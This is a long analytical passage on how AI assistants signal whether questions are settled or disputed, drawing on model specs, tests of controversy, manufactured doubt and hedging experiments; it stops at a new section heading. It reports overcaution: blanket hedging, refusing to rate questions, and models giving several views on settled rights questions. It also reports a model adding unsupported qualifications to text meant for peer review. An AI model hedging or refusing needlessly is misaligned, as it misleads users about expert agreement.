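It is harder to say how far models follow these instructions. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, scored OpenAI's models on 596 prompts and found that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the later GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. But the prompts cover 225 points across the whole document, fewer than three per point on average, so the totals provide very little evidence about objectivity. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models from six developers, found that OpenAI's models did comparatively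 well at presenting varied political opinions. But presenting varied opinions, which the vaccine specimen also does, is only half of what the position requires.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for scenarios in which the principles in model specs give unclear or conflicting guidance. In one, about vaccines, OpenAI's models behaved alike but violated several principles. The paper attributes this to a tension between adhering to particular scientific positions and representing every perspective, and concludes more generally that the instruction to be objective leaves "substantial room for interpretation". Due weight, which means presenting perspectives in proportion to their standing, would remove much of this tension. But a model can apply it only if it correctly judges that the controversy over vaccines is political and not a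 live dispute among experts.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec, describes at length the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude. It asks for calibrated claims, and for several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. It also tells Claude to avoid "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague or noncommittal answers to stay out of controversy. The vaccine specimen would fail on this last point, however polite it is. But because the document asks for several perspectives whether the missing consensus is empirical or moral, a model could follow it and still leave the reader unsure which kind of disagreement they were looking at.

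### What has to go right

Stating the difference in words works only if the assistant writes the sentence, the reader notices it and it is accurate. If the assistant leaves the sentence out or the reader misses it, the reader can end up worse off than if the assistant never wrote such sentences. The reader from the earlier example gives "settled" and "disputed" a 50% chance each. Suppose this reader knows that the assistant states settled facts plainly and adds "experts disagree" to 90% of its answers on disputed questions. Out of 100 answers, 55 will come without the warning, 50 of them on settled questions and 5 on disputed ones. When the warning is missing, the reader should be about 91% sure that the question is settled.

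That is reasonable on average, but it makes the five disputed questions without a warning look settled. If the assistant added the warning 99% of the time, there would be fewer such cases, but in each one the reader would be 99% sure that the question was settled. Readers can make the same mistake if they skim past the warning or if a friend emails them only the paragraph without it. An answer can reduce this risk by stating the question's standing first, as the three rewritten specimens do, and by marking settled questions as well as disputed ones, so that a missing label looks like an omission.

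Accuracy depends on sorting the questions correctly, and both companies leave much of that to the model. OpenAI lists "communicating uncertainty well" among the skills that explicit rules may never fully capture. Anthropic goes further and generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules, partly because narrow training can have wide effects. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the user, might come to care more about covering itself than about helping. A rule that every answer must mention opposing views could plausibly go wrong in the same way, and would resemble the defensive balance that Tuchman found in newspapers.

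Askell and colleagues acknowledge that relying on judgement makes behaviour less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate. This weakens one of the main reasons for preferring words to tone, which is that anyone can check whether a statement such as "economists disagree" is true. It is much harder to predict which questions a model will treat as disputed.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* relies more on rules, with different standards for different types of question, such as factual questions, "should" questions and questions with loaded premises. Rules make the approach easier to predict, but these types depend largely on how the user phrased the question. "Do vaccines cause autism?" and "Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment?" have the same form, and somebody still has to decide that only the first is settled. Wikipedia's editors make such decisions in public and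 argue about them at length, but the site's co-founder Larry Sanger, in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, questions whether a consensus that needs enforcing is a consensus at all.

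## The objection that rating contestedness takes a side

Both positions so far assume that an assistant can tell readers how contested a question is without joining the argument. A third position holds that an assistant takes a side whenever it rates contestedness. Calling a question settled amounts to telling one side that it has lost, and saying that experts disagree helps whichever side was losing. On this view, no voice or label can be neutral about how contested a question is.

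Ratings almost certainly have such effects. A parent who hears that scientists are still debating whether vaccines cause autism may put off a child's vaccination without believing that vaccines are dangerous. The deeper objection is that anyone who rates a question has to decide who counts as an expert and how much evidence is enough, which are often the very things the parties disagree about.

### Three tests of controversy

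Teachers faced this problem long before chatbots did. *What is a controversial issue?* (2012) describes a common rule that teachers should teach settled issues "directively", by endorsing an answer, and controversial ones without endorsing any. To follow it, a teacher has to know which issues are controversial, and philosophers of education have proposed three main tests for this.

Under the behavioural test, a question is controversial if many people disagree about it. Anyone can apply this test by counting how many people hold each view, without judging who is right. The philosopher Robert Dearden objected in 1981 that it would let people create a controversy by denying something, however bad their reasons. Whether the Holocaust happened would become a controversial question because some people deny it.

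Dearden preferred an epistemic test, under which a question is controversial if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. He took "reason" to mean the public knowledge and standards of evidence available at the time, so new research can make a question controversial or settle it. Michael Hand defended this test in a 2008 article, arguing that education should above all make students able and willing to think rationally. Under this test, a teacher should teach an answer as true if the evidence supports it well enough, even if many parents object.

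Under the political test, a question is controversial if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal rights and freedom of conscience, don't settle it. Schools could then teach that slavery is wrong, but not that a religious life is better than a secular one. In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson (2023) defends the epistemic test against a related view, that politically reasonable people must be able to accept both an educational policy and its justification.

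The three tests give different results for "Do vaccines cause autism?" By the behavioural test the question is controversial, since about half of surveyed parents of autistic children think vaccines played a role, according to the CDC. By the epistemic test it is settled. The political test gives no sensible result, because equality and freedom imply nothing about the causes of autism. Taken literally, it would make every factual question controversial, including whether the Earth is round. Its defenders can reply that they meant it for moral questions, or that citizens also share the accepted findings of science. The second reply requires somebody to decide which findings those are, which means using the epistemic test.

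People who choose a test usually know in advance how it will classify the questions they care about. Of the three tests, the epistemic one comes closest to the idea of a settled fact and seems best for factual questions, but it can also produce results that many people would call partisan. In 2007 Hand used it to argue that schools should teach as settled that there is nothing morally wrong with homosexuality. Even someone who agrees with every step of the argument could understand why a conservative religious parent wouldn't see the result as neutral. In *The Controversy Over Controversies*, Warnick and Spencer Smith (2014) argue for more flexibility.

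One way to be more flexible is to describe who disagrees. The philosopher Emily Robertson distinguishes disputes between experts and a large part of the public from disputes only among experts, according to a summary on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog. The dispute over vaccines and autism is of the first kind. "Experts and many parents disagree" is more informative than "controversial", and even a parent who blames vaccines might accept that description, unless they disagreed about who counts as an expert.

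Researchers who build tests for AI models have to make the same choice. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which models ought to stay neutral. Where they had data on how people answered, they mostly kept questions on which no more than 70% gave the same answer, a numerical version of the behavioural test. They took other questions from existing collections of debated topics. The benchmark therefore includes both "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" and a question about whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. A model that answers "no" to the first is counted as failing to stay neutral.

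### Manufactured controversy and premature closure

People have deliberately exploited the behavioural test. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies responded when research began to link smoking to lung cancer. Company heads met in New York in December 1953 and hired a public relations firm. The next month they published a "Frank Statement" in newspapers across the country, telling smokers that the authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer and promising to pay for more research. A tobacco executive summed up the strategy as "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

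The cigarette companies only needed smokers to think that scientists were still arguing, not that cigarettes were safe. In early 1954 there was some truth in this, since the main studies were recent and a few eminent statisticians rejected their conclusion. There was very little truth in it after the US Surgeon General's report of 1964, but the companies kept saying much the same thing. A rating of how contested a question is can therefore be defensible at first and become false as the evidence changes.

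Leah Ceccarelli, who studies the rhetoric of science, calls a controversy "manufactured" when someone tells the public that scientists are debating a matter on which they overwhelmingly agree. Her 2011 article covers AIDS denial in South Africa, climate change and evolution. People who manufacture a controversy tend to appeal to fairness and open inquiry, so scientists who refuse to debate look dogmatic, while those who agree seem to confirm that there is something to debate. An assistant that answers every question with "there are several perspectives" in effect confirms the same thing.

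Authorities also make the opposite mistake of declaring a question closed too early. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization said in a social media post beginning with the word "FACT" that COVID-19 was not airborne. Specialists in airborne particles disagreed, and 239 scientists backed a public appeal that July for health authorities to take airborne spread seriously. During 2021, the organization changed its guidance to say that people could catch the virus by inhaling tiny particles containing it. Someone who had trusted the original label would have washed their hands but left the windows shut. An assistant that repeated the label would have made the scientists who were right seem unreliable.

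A committee of the same organization found no link between vaccines and autism, so a sceptic may fairly ask why anyone should trust that finding more than the organization's March 2020 statement on how the virus spread. The vaccine committee had many large studies to go on, whereas in March 2020 the virus had been known for about three months and there was little direct evidence on how it spread. An assistant that rated questions by the confidence of official statements would have treated the two cases alike.

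### The CDC's page and Wikipedia's article on Gaza

The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said he personally ordered the CDC's November 2025 change to its page on vaccines and autism, according to Pharmacy Times' *CDC's Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging*. In the new text, the agency rejects its earlier denial of a link, but it kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" and added an asterisk. The CDC explained in a footnote that it kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy. The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration still told readers on other pages that there was no link, according to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage*.

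The agency revised the page again in July 2026, changing only the footnote, which now states that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that Cassidy called the revision a sign of good faith and agreed to support the administration's nominee to lead the CDC, but insisted that the page was still wrong. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism scientists, objected that researchers know a great deal about the causes, which are mainly genetic. The revised page still cited a recently retracted study, according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. By mid-August President Trump had publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism and ordered changes to the vaccines, as Seitz and Armour (2026) report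 in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*.

This is a strong example for the third position, because a senator and a health department bargained over whether a government page would call a question settled, and the outcome helped decide a vote on a nomination. But the research did not change when the footnote did, and the statement "Vaccines do not cause autism" can be both a political move and true. In *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), Michigan Public quotes the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, who counted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries.

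The CDC's best argument is that "vaccines" is too broad a term. Much of the research concerns the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The agency accepts that official reviews found strong evidence of no association there, although it criticises the underlying studies. For the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, it cites a 2012 Institute of Medicine review that found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a causal link. Federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 did not change that finding. Anyone who rates each vaccine separately will find that researchers have studied some much less than others, and a careful answer could mention that gap. But the reviewers reported a lack of usable studies, and the CDC presents this as if it were close to finding that experts suspect a link.

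The dispute over Wikipedia's article on Gaza is a harder case. In July 2024 editors renamed the article "Gaza genocide", from a longer title beginning "Allegations of genocide". By the autumn of 2025 its opening sentence presented the genocide as fact, without attribution. That November Jimmy Wales, one of the site's founders, wrote on the article's discussion page that this broke the neutrality policy because the claim was highly contested. He proposed an opening saying that governments, non-governmental organisations and legal bodies had either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description.

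Many editors replied that the policy gives most weight to the most reliable sources, that genocide scholars had largely come to agree, and that government denials should count for much less. A United Nations commission of inquiry had concluded in September 2025 that Israel was committing genocide. Israel rejected the finding, and the International Court of Justice had not yet ruled on the case South Africa brought in 2023.

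Wales and the editors appealed to the same rule, which forbids stating seriously contested assertions as facts, but they disagreed about whose disagreement makes an assertion seriously contested. Wales counted governments, which is close to the behavioural test, and the editors counted specialists, which is close to the epistemic one. Genocide is also a legal category that requires an intent to destroy a group, so it is unclear whether the relevant experts are historians, lawyers or judges. Even the title favours one side, whether it is "Gaza genocide" or "Allegations of genocide". A summary could avoid some of these problems by reporting what the commission, the scholars, the court and the governments have each concluded, but it would still have to put one of them first.

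### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Some researchers accept that perfect neutrality is impossible and try to approximate it. Stray (2025) proposes "maximum equal approval" in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. For a controversial question, researchers would show people on each side several candidate answers and ask whether each one fairly includes their view among others. They would then choose the answer with the highest approval rate that is equal across all sides.

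Suppose 80% of one side and 30% of the other approve of answer A, 55% of each side approve of answer B, and 20% of each side approve of answer C. A and B have the same average approval, but A's is lopsided. B and C each get equal approval from both sides, and B's rate is higher, so B is the neutral answer. In a very bitter dispute, the best available answer might be more like C, because people who feel strongly tend to see even careful coverage as biased against them.

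This lets researchers measure neutrality without deciding which side is right. But it applies only after someone has decided that the question is controversial and which sides to survey. For example, Stray thinks it would be tiresome for an assistant to hedge about the shape of the Earth with most users, but that it should include the best arguments for a flat Earth when talking to someone who believes in one. A position is included if many people hold it or if it is consequential for them. Stray acknowledges that an adversary could therefore cheat by making a position look more widely held than it is, which is roughly what the tobacco companies did.

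Both sides can also approve an answer containing a mistake that favours neither. Stray asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide and, without surveying anyone, judged that the most balanced of three answers was probably the right default. That answer ended with the claim that "genocide" is not a standard term in international law, but the Genocide Convention has defined it since 1948. Stray expects people who value accuracy not to approve a sloppy answer, but both sides might easily overlook this error if they checked only whether the answer included their own view.

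Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the centre of the political spectrum is itself a political position, that tolerance is a value some people reject, and that taking no position tends to favour whoever is already stronger. They propose eight approximations of neutrality, each with drawbacks. Within one answer, a model can refuse, give related information that avoids the question, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label its bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, reflect each user's own leanings, or publish its known biases. The eighth is a market of many systems with different biases.

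Refusing to answer treats both sides equally but helps nobody. Presenting all reasonable views is more useful, but the developer has to decide which views are reasonable, and Fisher and colleagues warn that this approach can give weak views undeserved credibility. They suggest using a decision tree to choose a technique, but admit that "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is difficult to place in one because people will interpret the tree's questions differently.

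The researchers also had to rate questions for their experiment. They decided that questions about universal rights, based on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, needed a direct answer, while questions from a political quiz needed several views. This is roughly the political test. GPT-4o gave direct answers to 65% of the rights questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 69% of them. Whether Claude was too cautious depends on whether one accepts the researchers' classification, which they call subjective. Both models are now well out of date, but judging newer ones would raise the same problem.

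### Can a model find out what experts think?

If the epistemic test is the right one for factual questions, an assistant needs to know what experts think, and for most questions nobody has polled them. The assistant might be able to infer their views from what they have published. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, using research on superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. In ordinary superconductors, vibrations of the crystal make electrons pair up. Physicists have argued since the 1980s about what makes them pair up in high-temperature superconductors.

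The researchers found about 180,000 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited 10% from each year. A program grouped the papers by topic, and experts refined the groups into nine possible mechanisms. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how far it supported each mechanism, guided by 25 examples prepared by experts. About 5,400 papers supported at least one mechanism, and these papers supported 1.8 mechanisms on average.

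The result suggests a field in dispute. Three mechanisms for superconductivity have most of the support: crystal vibrations, magnetic fluctuations, and strong repulsion between electrons. How much support each has depends on the material. Crystal vibrations dominated the early literature, then lost support after physicists discovered the copper-based superconductors in the late 1980s. An assistant with this map could tell a reader which explanations have support for which materials, which is more informative than "experts disagree".

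The scores were fairly stable when the researchers took a sample of 50 papers and reworded the instructions and abstracts, changed the randomness of the model's output, and substituted other OpenAI models. Changing the model made the most difference, but the overall pattern remained. Stable scores can still be wrong, though, and models from one company may make the same mistakes. The main evidence of accuracy is that the map agrees with what specialists already believed. This is reassuring, but it would be less help in a field where nobody knew what to expect.

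The map also depends on how the researchers count. In a second version they weighted each paper by its citations and by how recently physicists had introduced its methods:

new score = Z × O × C × average of e^(−0.05 × (2026 − t))

Here O is the original score, C the number of citations, t the year each of the paper's methods appeared, and Z a constant that keeps the totals comparable. A method from 1986 gets about a seventh of the weight of one from 2026. With these weights, copper-based superconductors shifted towards an explanation involving waves of electric charge. Elemental superconductors such as lead shifted away from crystal vibrations, which is the textbook explanation for them. Cheng and colleagues take these shifts as a sign that reinterpretations are emerging. But the formula could just as well be making settled physics look less settled, because it gives less weight to the old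 methods that established it.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge another problem: their system can't distinguish citations that support a paper from those that attack it. This may not matter much among superconductivity researchers, but it would be a serious problem on vaccines. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper suggesting a link with autism, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010, has more than a thousand citations, largely from critics. The method also counts papers, whereas a poll would count people, so every paper a physicist wrote before changing sides in 2015 still counts for the old side.

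The model that does the scoring may also take sides. Radharapu and colleagues found that five models were mostly neutral on questions without a consensus when they could choose a neutral answer, but took sides much more often when they had to judge arguments written by a model. Scoring how far a physics paper supports a mechanism is a narrower task, and models may be better at it. Still, a model that gives balanced answers as an assistant may not be balanced when it rates a literature.

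### Refusing to rate

If these difficulties led an assistant to decline to rate questions and to answer them all in the same form, every question would appear equally contested, even if the aim was to let readers make up their own minds. The reader in the earlier example came away from a two-sided answer thinking the matter was probably disputed, whether or not it was. In 1965, an assistant that presented both views on smoking without saying how many doctors held each would have helped the tobacco companies.

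Inaction doesn't always favour the more powerful side, so Fisher and colleagues' remark that it favours the stronger side needs qualifying. Which side gains depends on what readers already believe. An assistant protects a widely accepted false claim by staying silent, and undermines a widely accepted true one by making a show of balance. Either way, it has affected the dispute without having to defend a judgement about it.

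This reply works better against an assistant that treats every question the same way than against one that is selective. An assistant that explains how vaccines work without mentioning autism hasn't rated anything. An assistant also hasn't rated anything if it says it doesn't know how experts divide on an obscure question, as long as it doesn't say this about every question. The reply also doesn't show that any particular rating is right. The World Health Organization rated how settled the question of airborne spread was in March 2020, and readers would have been better off if it hadn't.

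An assistant that rates how contested a question is can make its rating easier to dispute by stating the basis for it. For example, it could write that nearly all researchers who have studied vaccines and autism reject a link, that a World Health Organization committee agreed in 2025 after reviewing 31 studies, and that the CDC has maintained since November 2025 that the studies don't rule one out. This still takes a side, since it leads with the researchers and gives the number of studies. But a reader who distrusts the committee can see which part of the argument relies on it and can look at the studies themselves.

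## What readers infer from hedges and confident wording

The case against an even tone depends on readers judging how settled a claim is partly from its wording. Psychologists have long tested a simple version of this idea by asking people to put numbers on words such as "likely". The answers show how much readers can learn about certainty from wording alone.

### What "very likely" means to readers

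Some of the best evidence concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its authors follow an official scale in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 people from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability the authors had in mind and its lowest and highest possible values. One group saw only the sentences, a second could also open the official scale at any time, and two more saw a range of numbers beside each term.

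Among readers who saw no numbers in the text, the median estimate for "very likely" was 86%, but a quarter put it below 70%. The median was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Half of the sentences with these two terms contained a double negative, which may have confused readers, although the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. When numbers appeared beside the terms, the medians moved to 24% for "unlikely", 17% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "very likely", and the share of estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%.

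A follow-up published in 2014 covered 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Budescu (2016) explains in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that one group received eight sentences and the official scale, while the other also saw the numbers beside each term. The table gives the share of estimates that fell within the official range.

| Term | Official meaning | Scale provided separately | Numbers beside the term |
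|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | above 90% | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the authors intended. Most read "very likely" as around 70%, according to Budescu's university, Fordham.

Readers also differ in how they interpret hedges. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains that one person may consistently take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%, though context can also change how the same person interprets the word.

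Hedges convey something about certainty, but readers take them to mean odds closer to even than the writer intended. This is a problem for anyone who hedges a nearly settled claim. If people read "Vaccines very likely do not cause autism" as they read the IPCC's sentences, many would think there was a substantial chance of a link.

### How sure people are of an AI's answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o gave by default for their answers to exam or trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each answer was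 correct.

GPT-3.5's own confidence differed from its accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, while readers' confidence differed by 26 points, mostly because they were too confident. The gap was similar for PaLM2 and much smaller for GPT-4o. Readers were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When one of each was chosen at random, GPT-3.5's confidence was higher for the correct answer 75% of the time, but readers' confidence was higher for it only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence was a useful indicator of their reliability, but their ordinary prose mostly failed to convey it.

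In the second set, with 179 people, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. For all three models, readers became more confident with each step up in stated certainty. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A longer answer can therefore seem better founded than it is, even if it contains no boosters.

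Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. Readers of GPT-3.5's explanations rated a correct answer higher than an incorrect one 69% of the time, up from 59%. The researchers chose the cut-offs for "sure" and "not sure" to get good results on the same data, which inflates this figure, but the average across all the cut-offs they tried was still 65%. Readers' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but usually didn't know enough to choose a better one.

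People also relied more on confident wording in other experiments. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". They relied on it more often when it began with the plainer "I would answer it's" (68%) than with "I'm pretty sure it's" (52%). This fits the earlier point that a bare statement already sounds fairly confident, and that a mild booster can make readers wonder why the writer needed it.

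*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) measured people's confidence in their own answers before and after they saw a model's. Average confidence rose from 67% to 78% when people saw only the model's answer, and from 69% to 85% when they also saw its confidence, although accuracy improved by about the same amount in both groups (6 and 7.5 points). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

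These are controlled experiments, mostly on questions with a known answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that people in real conversations see many cues at once, including citations, which can increase trust even when they do little to support the claim. A hedge probably matters less in a long answer with links than in a one-sentence answer to a trivia question.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

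The wording of a hedge can suggest that the speaker is unsure ("I'm not sure, but it seems so") or that the subject itself is unclear ("It's not clear, but it seems so"). *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested both wordings on 404 Americans who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that half of its answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, assigned at random to right and wrong answers.

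| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

The first-person group differed significantly from the group that saw no hedges on every measure in the table, and the impersonal group on none. Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have the stronger effect. But agreement dropped more within the impersonal group, where people agreed with 85% of the answers without a hedge and 71% of those with one, than within the first-person group (79% to 73%). Impersonal hedges clearly made people less likely to agree with the answers they were attached to, while first-person hedges may have made people a little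 more wary of the system as a whole.

### When hedging helps and when it hurts

A hedge protects people from a wrong answer, but it can also talk them out of a right one. In the impersonal group, hedging raised the share of correct responses from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. If an assistant hedges at random and a share w of its answers are wrong, these figures imply an average change, in percentage points, of

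15.2w − 11.7(1 − w).

This is positive only if more than about 43% of the answers are wrong. Random hedging could therefore help in this experiment, where the AI was wrong half the time. On the same figures, an assistant that was wrong 5% of the time would lower its users' accuracy by about 10 points on the questions where it hedged. The calculation is rough, because the figures come from an exploratory analysis and people might react differently to an assistant they knew to be reliable. But it shows why hedging everything is a bad policy for a source that is usually right.

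Hedges are more useful when they appear on the doubtful answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) asked 210 people to judge from an AI system's messages whether it had placed puzzle pieces correctly. When the messages were generic, people rated correct and incorrect placements about the same. When the messages were hedged, they rated the correct ones 28 points higher on a 100-point scale. In a separate exploratory group, the model supplied its own hedges. Those messages sounded just as unsure, but the difference in ratings was only 9 points.

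Hedging also affects how people see the speaker, but the research on this is more mixed. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system but didn't significantly change their view of its competence, honesty or goodwill. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it". Impersonal hedges didn't reduce willingness to use the system, perhaps because people don't blame a speaker for a hard question.

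*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) cites some studies finding that admitting uncertainty makes a speaker look less competent, and others finding that it increases trust in scientists. The studies may partly be measuring different things, since a hedge can make a claim less persuasive and its author more believable. One cited study, on COVID-19 vaccines, found that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but more trusting.

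The effect on credibility also depends on whether the claim turns out to be true. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once people learned they were wrong, while trust in speakers who had hedged was more resilient. This is a good reason to hedge about the minimum wage, where new studies might overturn today's best estimate. It is a much weaker reason to hedge about vaccines and autism, because an assistant that plainly says there is no link is very unlikely to have to retract it.

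Readers may also discount a hedge if they suspect a motive for it. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the system hedged to seem thoughtful, to protect its credibility or to avoid liability. That suspicion would sometimes be justified, given how many unsupported qualifications GPT-6-astra added to text that had to pass peer review. A reader who has come to see hedges as legal boilerplate could easily ignore one that reflects real uncertainty.

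### An unsure speaker or a divided field

Almost all of these experiments measure how likely readers think a claim is to be true, or whether they act on it, rather than how many experts they think agree with it. But the complaint about even tone is largely that it misleads readers about expert agreement. A reader who concludes that the assistant isn't sure whether vaccines cause autism can go and ask a doctor, while one who concludes that scientists are divided may see no point in asking.

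Kim and colleagues came close to testing this distinction when they asked participants why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. In the impersonal group, 52% said that it had found conflicting or unreliable information or that the question was inherently hard, compared with 41% in the first-person group. People in the first-person group were more likely to blame the system's limitations (21% compared with 7%). With fewer than 100 people in each group, the first difference could easily be due to chance, though the second is harder to attribute to chance. The answers don't show whether people thought experts disagreed, since a search engine can find conflicting web pages on a question experts agree on.

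Juanchich and colleagues measured the second inference in eight experiments with 4,150 people. They compared negative phrases such as "it is unlikely", which draw attention to the chance that something won't happen, with positive ones such as "there is a small possibility", which draw attention to the chance that it will. People took both to mean a probability of around 20%, but drew very different conclusions about the scientists.

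In one experiment, 481 people imagined a televised discussion in which a climate scientist gave a forecast about a 3°C temperature rise. When the scientist called it "unlikely", 48% thought the speaker disagreed with the other scientists and 22% thought the speaker agreed. When the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of it, 22% thought the speaker disagreed and 47% thought the speaker agreed. In another experiment, about 800 people read an IPCC forecast about global warming reaching 3°C and estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with it. The average estimate was 42 when the forecast used the word "unlikely", 59 when it used "a small probability" and 62 when it gave a probability of 10–33%.

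The explanation is close to Grice's implicature. People often use "unlikely" to contradict someone. In earlier research, speakers were more likely to call a 30% chance "unlikely" after someone else had said 50%, and "a chance" after someone else had said 10%. Readers who see "unlikely" may therefore assume that someone disagrees, even if the text never mentions such a person.

This is strong evidence that wording alone can change how much agreement people perceive, but the size of the effect varied greatly. In newspaper headlines, it was very large for a forecast about temperature in Australia and small for one about rainfall in Africa. It also shrank or disappeared when the forecast was higher than people already expected, so their existing views on the climate mattered too. A low estimate of agreement is also ambiguous. Someone who says that 42 of 100 scientists would agree may think the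 field is split, but someone who hears a lone scientist disagree with a panel may give a low estimate because they think everyone else is united.

The experiments also compared two ways of stating the same low probability, both from scientists or a scientific body. They didn't compare "may reduce employment" with "reduces employment", or test an AI assistant. Few studies measure whether readers take an ordinary hedge as a sign that experts disagree, or a flat statement as a sign that they agree. It is plausible that an even tone misleads readers in this way, but the evidence mainly addresses a slightly different question.

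### Whether readers adjust to a source

An even tone would do less harm if people learned what a particular source means by its words. The IPCC experiments tested the most favourable case, in which the source publishes a scale defining its terms and the reader has it at hand. In the 2009 experiment by Budescu and colleagues, a reader's whole range for each of the four main terms, from lowest to highest estimate, lay within the official range only 6% of the time without the scale and 14% of the time with it. In the 2014 study, people who received the scale still gave estimates outside the official range nearly three times out of four.

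People adjusted their interpretations more when the numbers appeared beside the probability word. Narrower printed ranges also led them to give narrower ranges of their own. So people can use a source's definitions, but they don't reliably apply them when the definitions are on another page. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) say in *Verbal probabilities* that people often ignore guidelines that define these words. People would probably also ignore a notice that an assistant's tone doesn't show how settled a question is, unless it appeared next to the claim.

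Learning from experience could work better, and the experiments on confident speakers suggest that people revise their trust when they find out that someone was wrong. But this requires feedback, and some questions provide much less of it than others. A person who asks an assistant for the capital of Australia may soon discover a mistake, while someone who gets a confident answer about the minimum wage may never learn that economists disagree, because nothing in ordinary life will contradict the answer.

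There is a hint that people also learn to read a missing hedge as a sign of confidence. Participants in Kim and colleagues' impersonal group agreed with 85% of unhedged answers, compared with 81% in the group that never saw a hedge. This would fit the earlier worry that warnings on some answers make the others look settled. But the first-person group agreed with only 79% of its unhedged answers, and the researchers didn't test these differences.

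Each participant in that experiment answered eight questions in one sitting. To find out whether a year of using an assistant with an even tone teaches people to ignore its tone, researchers would have to show participants many of its answers on settled and disputed questions, then ask how many experts they think agree on each.

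## Whether models sound the same on every kind of question

A uniform tone can mislead readers only if models use one. To test this, researchers could ask a model settled questions, disputed questions and questions of value in the same form, and compare how firmly it answers each kind. Several studies have come close, but they have usually varied something other than the kind of question.

### One set of questions in five phrasings

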